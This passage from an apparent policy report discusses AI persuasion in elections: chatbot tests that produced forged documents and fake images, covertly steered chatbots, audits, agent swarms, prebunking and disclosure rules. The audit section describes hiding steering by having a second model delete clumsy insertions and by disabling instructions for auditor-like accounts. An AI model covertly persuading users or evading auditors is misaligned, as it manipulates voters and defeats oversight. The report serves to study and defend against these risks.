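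Tests of chatbots in 2026 gave mixed results. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an account in The Atlantic of researchers who asked chatbots for election misinformation. Several chatbots produced forged government documents, fake videos of officials, and realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and of FBI agents investigating a voter-registration group. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, got more encouraging results when he asked six chatbots about conspiracy theories, according to Bode and Groome. Companies may have trained their models more thoroughly to reject false claims than to refuse to make fake evidence for them.

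Neither set of tests measured whether a model would argue for a candidate in thousands of conversations, but the persuasion experiments suggest that most would. Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Grok all argued a political case when researchers told them to, and a campaign's request would look much like a researcher's.

Open models limit what company policies can do, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see how they use it or take it back. One of the British experiments made a small open model roughly as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Company policies still help, though more with detecting careless operators than with stopping determined ones, because operators who use a company's own service leave records that investigators can study.

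Schroeder and colleagues propose that leading laboratories also submit their models to standard tests of persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le have shown that such tests can distinguish more persuasive models from less persuasive ones. But campaigns could also use a public ranking to choose which model to buy, so it may be better to give regulators the detailed results and publish only whether a model exceeds a set level.

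### Audits of everyday chatbots

Phone rules don't cover a company steering its own chatbot, because nobody sends a message for them to apply to. Outside audits are the obvious alternative. The New York Times ran a simple one by giving the same ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. This kind of audit costs little and can show when answers shift, but a shift doesn't prove that the company intended it.

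A survey might miss that a chatbot has been told to slip in an aside only when a suitable subject comes up. The covert chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* mentioned its subject, basic income, in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 typical conversations would have a 97% chance of finding at least one mention. Recognising a mention as steering is harder, because an ordinary chatbot also brings up basic income sometimes. The auditor would need a comparison, such as an older version of the same chatbot, and far more conversations.

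An owner could also hide the steering. Velez and colleagues had a second model check each insertion, and their system deleted some clumsy ones before users saw them. A company could do the same, or switch the instruction off for accounts that behave like auditors. Auditors would therefore need to see the standing instructions or a random sample of real conversations. To protect users' privacy, the company could let an auditor's software classify the conversations and report only the totals.

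Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. The covert persuasion they tested moved opinion very little, so audits would mostly guard against an owner who tries something stronger. Audits seem worth their modest cost, because one company's decision can affect millions of people at once.

### Finding and deterring fake accounts

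Schroeder and colleagues made most of the proposals against agent swarms. They want platforms to look for coordination instead of judging whether posts are true, so that no company or government has to decide what is true. They acknowledge that their measures would make swarms more expensive rather than stop them.

| Measure | How it would help | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous detection of coordination | Finds accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent | Agents can learn to imitate real movements |
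| Optional labels on suspected posts | Lets users hide or demote them | A swarm could file false reports against opponents |
| Verified but anonymous accounts | Makes each fake persona harder to create | Many people lack identification, and thieves can hijack accounts |
| Small subscription fees | Makes thousands of accounts costly | Deters some real people too |
| A shared observatory for incidents | Lets researchers and platforms combine evidence | Depends on companies providing data |

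No trial cited in this report shows that any of these measures reduces a swarm's influence on voters. Platforms should also be careful about how they use detection. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of real accounts. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones, so if the platform banned them all, most of the banned accounts would be real. Platforms would do less harm by checking flagged accounts more closely and allowing appeals.

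Fees look weak against a well-funded operator. At a dollar a month each, a thousand personas would cost $6,000 over six months, a small sum for a government. Identity checks would cost such an operator more, but requiring real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. A better version would have an outside service confirm that each account belongs to a different real person without telling the platform who that person is. The platform would need to require new checks from time to time, since operators could buy or steal verified accounts.

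Platforms may not do any of this voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues suggest removing platforms that don't comply from app stores or advertising markets, but warn that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes. Shared incident reporting is a sensible first step because it carries less of that risk and would show how common swarms are.

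### Preparing voters for false claims

Another approach is to teach people about AI persuasion before they encounter it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that about 15 minutes of training, in which participants played the role of a language model, made them less susceptible to AI persuasion. The training also improved their AI literacy scores, but those scores didn't explain why they became less susceptible. A warning takes a few seconds, so the training would need to protect people for much longer than a warning does to be worth the time.

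*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prebunking, which means refuting a claim before people encounter it, protects against particular false claims. Between 24 October and 4 November 2024, 5,432 registered voters either read an AI-written article or talked with a chatbot that used the same information. The material concerned either non-citizens voting or errors in voter rolls. A control group got material on neutral topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted false rumours.

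Prebunking reduced agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reduction was still 0.20 points in a follow-up survey about a week after the election. Agreement with other rumours on the topic, which people had not read about, fell by more (0.48 points at first and 0.44 later), so the protection seems to extend beyond the claims that researchers chose to refute.

These changes are small compared with the gap between the parties. Republicans started at about 7.0 on the scale and Democrats at about 2.5. The experiment raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points before the election, but the effect was no longer detectable afterwards. By then, Trump's win had changed people's confidence much more than the experiment had, and Republicans had become more confident.

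Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as chatbots did. The article groups had only 624 people, so the study could have missed a small difference, but an election office with little money has no strong reason to build a chatbot. It can publish an article and ask local news outlets to carry it. Reaching voters would still be difficult, as it is for campaigns.

Prebunking is most relevant to the fear that swarms could make people reject a genuine election result. It does little, and should do little, to protect people against an agent that makes a fair argument for a candidate.

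### Free speech and small campaigns

Political speech has strong legal protection in the United States, so a rule that banned AI from arguing for candidates would probably fail in court. Courts have been more willing to uphold rules on how messages are delivered. In 2020 the Supreme Court heard the American Association of Political Consultants' challenge to the robocall law. The court struck down an exemption for calls collecting government debts because the exemption favoured one kind of speech over another, but it kept the ban on robocalls.

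Club for Growth also makes a serious argument that political calls are treated unequally, since the FCC has exempted some delivery and banking calls. The FCC could address this by narrowing those exemptions, which would protect phone users better than adding one for politics. A bank calling its own customer about fraud is also different from a campaign calling a stranger.

Compulsory disclosure is a lighter burden because the campaign can still make any argument. The required wording should be short and factual, because a long warning about manipulation could be harder to defend in court than a statement that the sender is an AI, even though the warning works better in experiments.

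Compliance costs fall hardest on small campaigns. A Senate campaign has lawyers who can follow rules that differ by state, while a school-board candidate may have only one volunteer. No federal law covers AI in elections, so a vendor with clients in many states also has to track each state's rules. States could help by adopting the same disclosure wording and requiring vendors to build it into their software. They could also exempt candidates who text only a few thousand people from keeping records, but still require disclosure, since it costs those candidates nothing.

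### Rules that would produce evidence

Campaigns already report what they spend, but a payment to a texting firm doesn't show whether people or AI agents wrote the replies. Election authorities could require campaigns and outside groups to report spending on AI agents that contact voters separately, along with how many people the agents contacted, how many replied and whether the agents were instructed to persuade. These totals would replace the figures vendors choose to release, but wouldn't show how many votes changed. Small campaigns might need a simpler form.

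To measure their effect on voting, campaigns would have to leave a random group of people uncontacted. If a campaign with a list of 1.1 million people didn't text a random 10% of them, it could use voting records to detect a rise in turnout of about 0.45 percentage points. That would be enough to detect the average effect of texts in local elections, but not the 0.25-point effect found in 2018. A vendor could detect smaller effects by combining its clients' results. If 50 campaigns each had lists of 100,000 and left out a random 10%, their combined data could detect an effect of about 0.2 points.

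Campaigns will hesitate to give up any votes. If contact raises turnout by 0.58 points on a list of 1.1 million supporters, leaving out 10% of the list would lose the campaign about 510 net votes, assuming 90% of the extra voters backed its candidate. That could decide a close race, so participation should be voluntary, and public money could pay for the follow-up surveys that campaigns rarely buy. After the election, the vendor could give researchers the random assignments and results, with names and message texts removed.

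Researchers could use the same arrangement to test disclosure. An agent could include one of several approved disclosures in its messages, chosen at random, ranging from a plain statement that it is an AI to an explicit warning that it is trying to persuade. Researchers could then use reply rates and a later survey to check whether the warning that worked on paid participants also works on people who receive an unexpected text.
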